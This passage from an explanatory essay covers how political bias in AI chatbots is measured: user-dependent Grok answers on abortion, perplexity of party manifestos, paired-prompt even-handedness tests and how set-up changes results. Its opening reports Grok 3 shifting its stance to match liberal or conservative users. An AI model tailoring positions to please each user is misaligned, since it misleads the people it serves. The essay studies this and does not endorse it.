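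*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* includes 250 conversations about abortion with each of two versions of Grok. When Grok 3 took a stance, its score averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. For Grok 4.3, tested five months later, the averages were 4.4 and 3.6. A single survey position could not describe Grok 3's answers to both groups, and Grok 4.3 would need its own measurement.

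### How predictable a party's text is

Base models are hard to interview, but every language model assigns probabilities to text. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, used this to study political parties without asking any questions. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text *t* of *L* tokens,

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(t) / L)

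where P(t) is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. If a text has two tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 1/4 and 1/16, P(t) is 1/64. The base-2 logarithm of that is −6, so the perplexity is 2³, or 8. A perfect prediction has a perplexity of 1.

Lerner and Yvon tested ten models, five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For the manifestos, they ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages by a related measure, the bits of information needed per character. The most predictable family got 4 points and the least predictable got 0, so a model that treated them alike would average 2 for each. These are the averages over all ten models:

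| Party family | Average points |
| --- | --- |
| Socialist and other left | 1.9 |
| Social democratic | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 |
| Conservative | 2.6 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.6 |

Models predict social democratic manifestos best, conservative ones second best and nationalist ones worst, so the order does not follow a left-right line. Predicting a text well also doesn't mean agreeing with it. A party's manifesto will be easier to predict if its phrases appear often in the news and harder if it uses unusual words, whatever opinions the model expresses about its policies. The method can therefore show which parties' texts a model handles poorly, which matters for tasks such as translation, but it can't place the model among voters.

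In speeches from the European Parliament, the parties whose sentences were harder for a base model to predict were also harder for its instruction-tuned version, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two models' perplexities. Lerner and Yvon conclude that instruction tuning hardly affects political fairness. This is compatible with the leftward shift that Aldahoul and colleagues found after tuning, because tuning could change which policies a model supports without changing which parties' sentences it predicts well.

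### Tests of even-handedness

Companies that sell chatbots mostly want to show that their chatbots treat both political sides alike. One way is to send a model matching requests from opposite sides, such as requests for an essay supporting stricter gun laws and another opposing them, and compare the quality of the replies. Anthropic published a paired-prompt test like this in late 2025.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports that the company's models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. When the models were biased, they mostly gave personal opinions, covered one side more fully, or escalated the user's charged language. The GPT-5 models showed 30% less bias than their predecessors. OpenAI estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses in real use show any sign of political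 bias.

That last figure looks far lower than the replay's partly because most conversations are not about politics. If 3.5% of ChatGPT's responses were political, as in the WildChat sample, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.3% of the political ones. That is still far below the 19% of original GPT answers that the replay's judges labelled liberal or conservative, but an answer can lean one way without breaking OpenAI's rules, and the models and judges also differed.

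Such results depend heavily on the test's set-up. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* describes a Washington Post investigation in which GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. A LessWrong post, *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, repeated the test without fringe questions, keeping only those on which at least 30% of Democrats took the left-leaning side and at least 30% of Republicans the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5's rate of left-only answers fell to 15.8%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the post reports a rate of 38.0% with the original set-up and 16.7% after removing the limit on answer length. A length limit leaves little room to present both sides, so it works much like a forced choice.

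Tests of even-handedness cannot measure a model's left-right position. A model passes if it refuses to write essays both for and against gun control, or if it writes both well, even if it would choose the liberal option on every survey question. Failing also doesn't prove that a model is further left than a group of voters, because the voters did not take the test. Someone who wants a chatbot that helps every user equally may care more about these results than about the model's survey position, and there is no reason to expect either result to predict the other.
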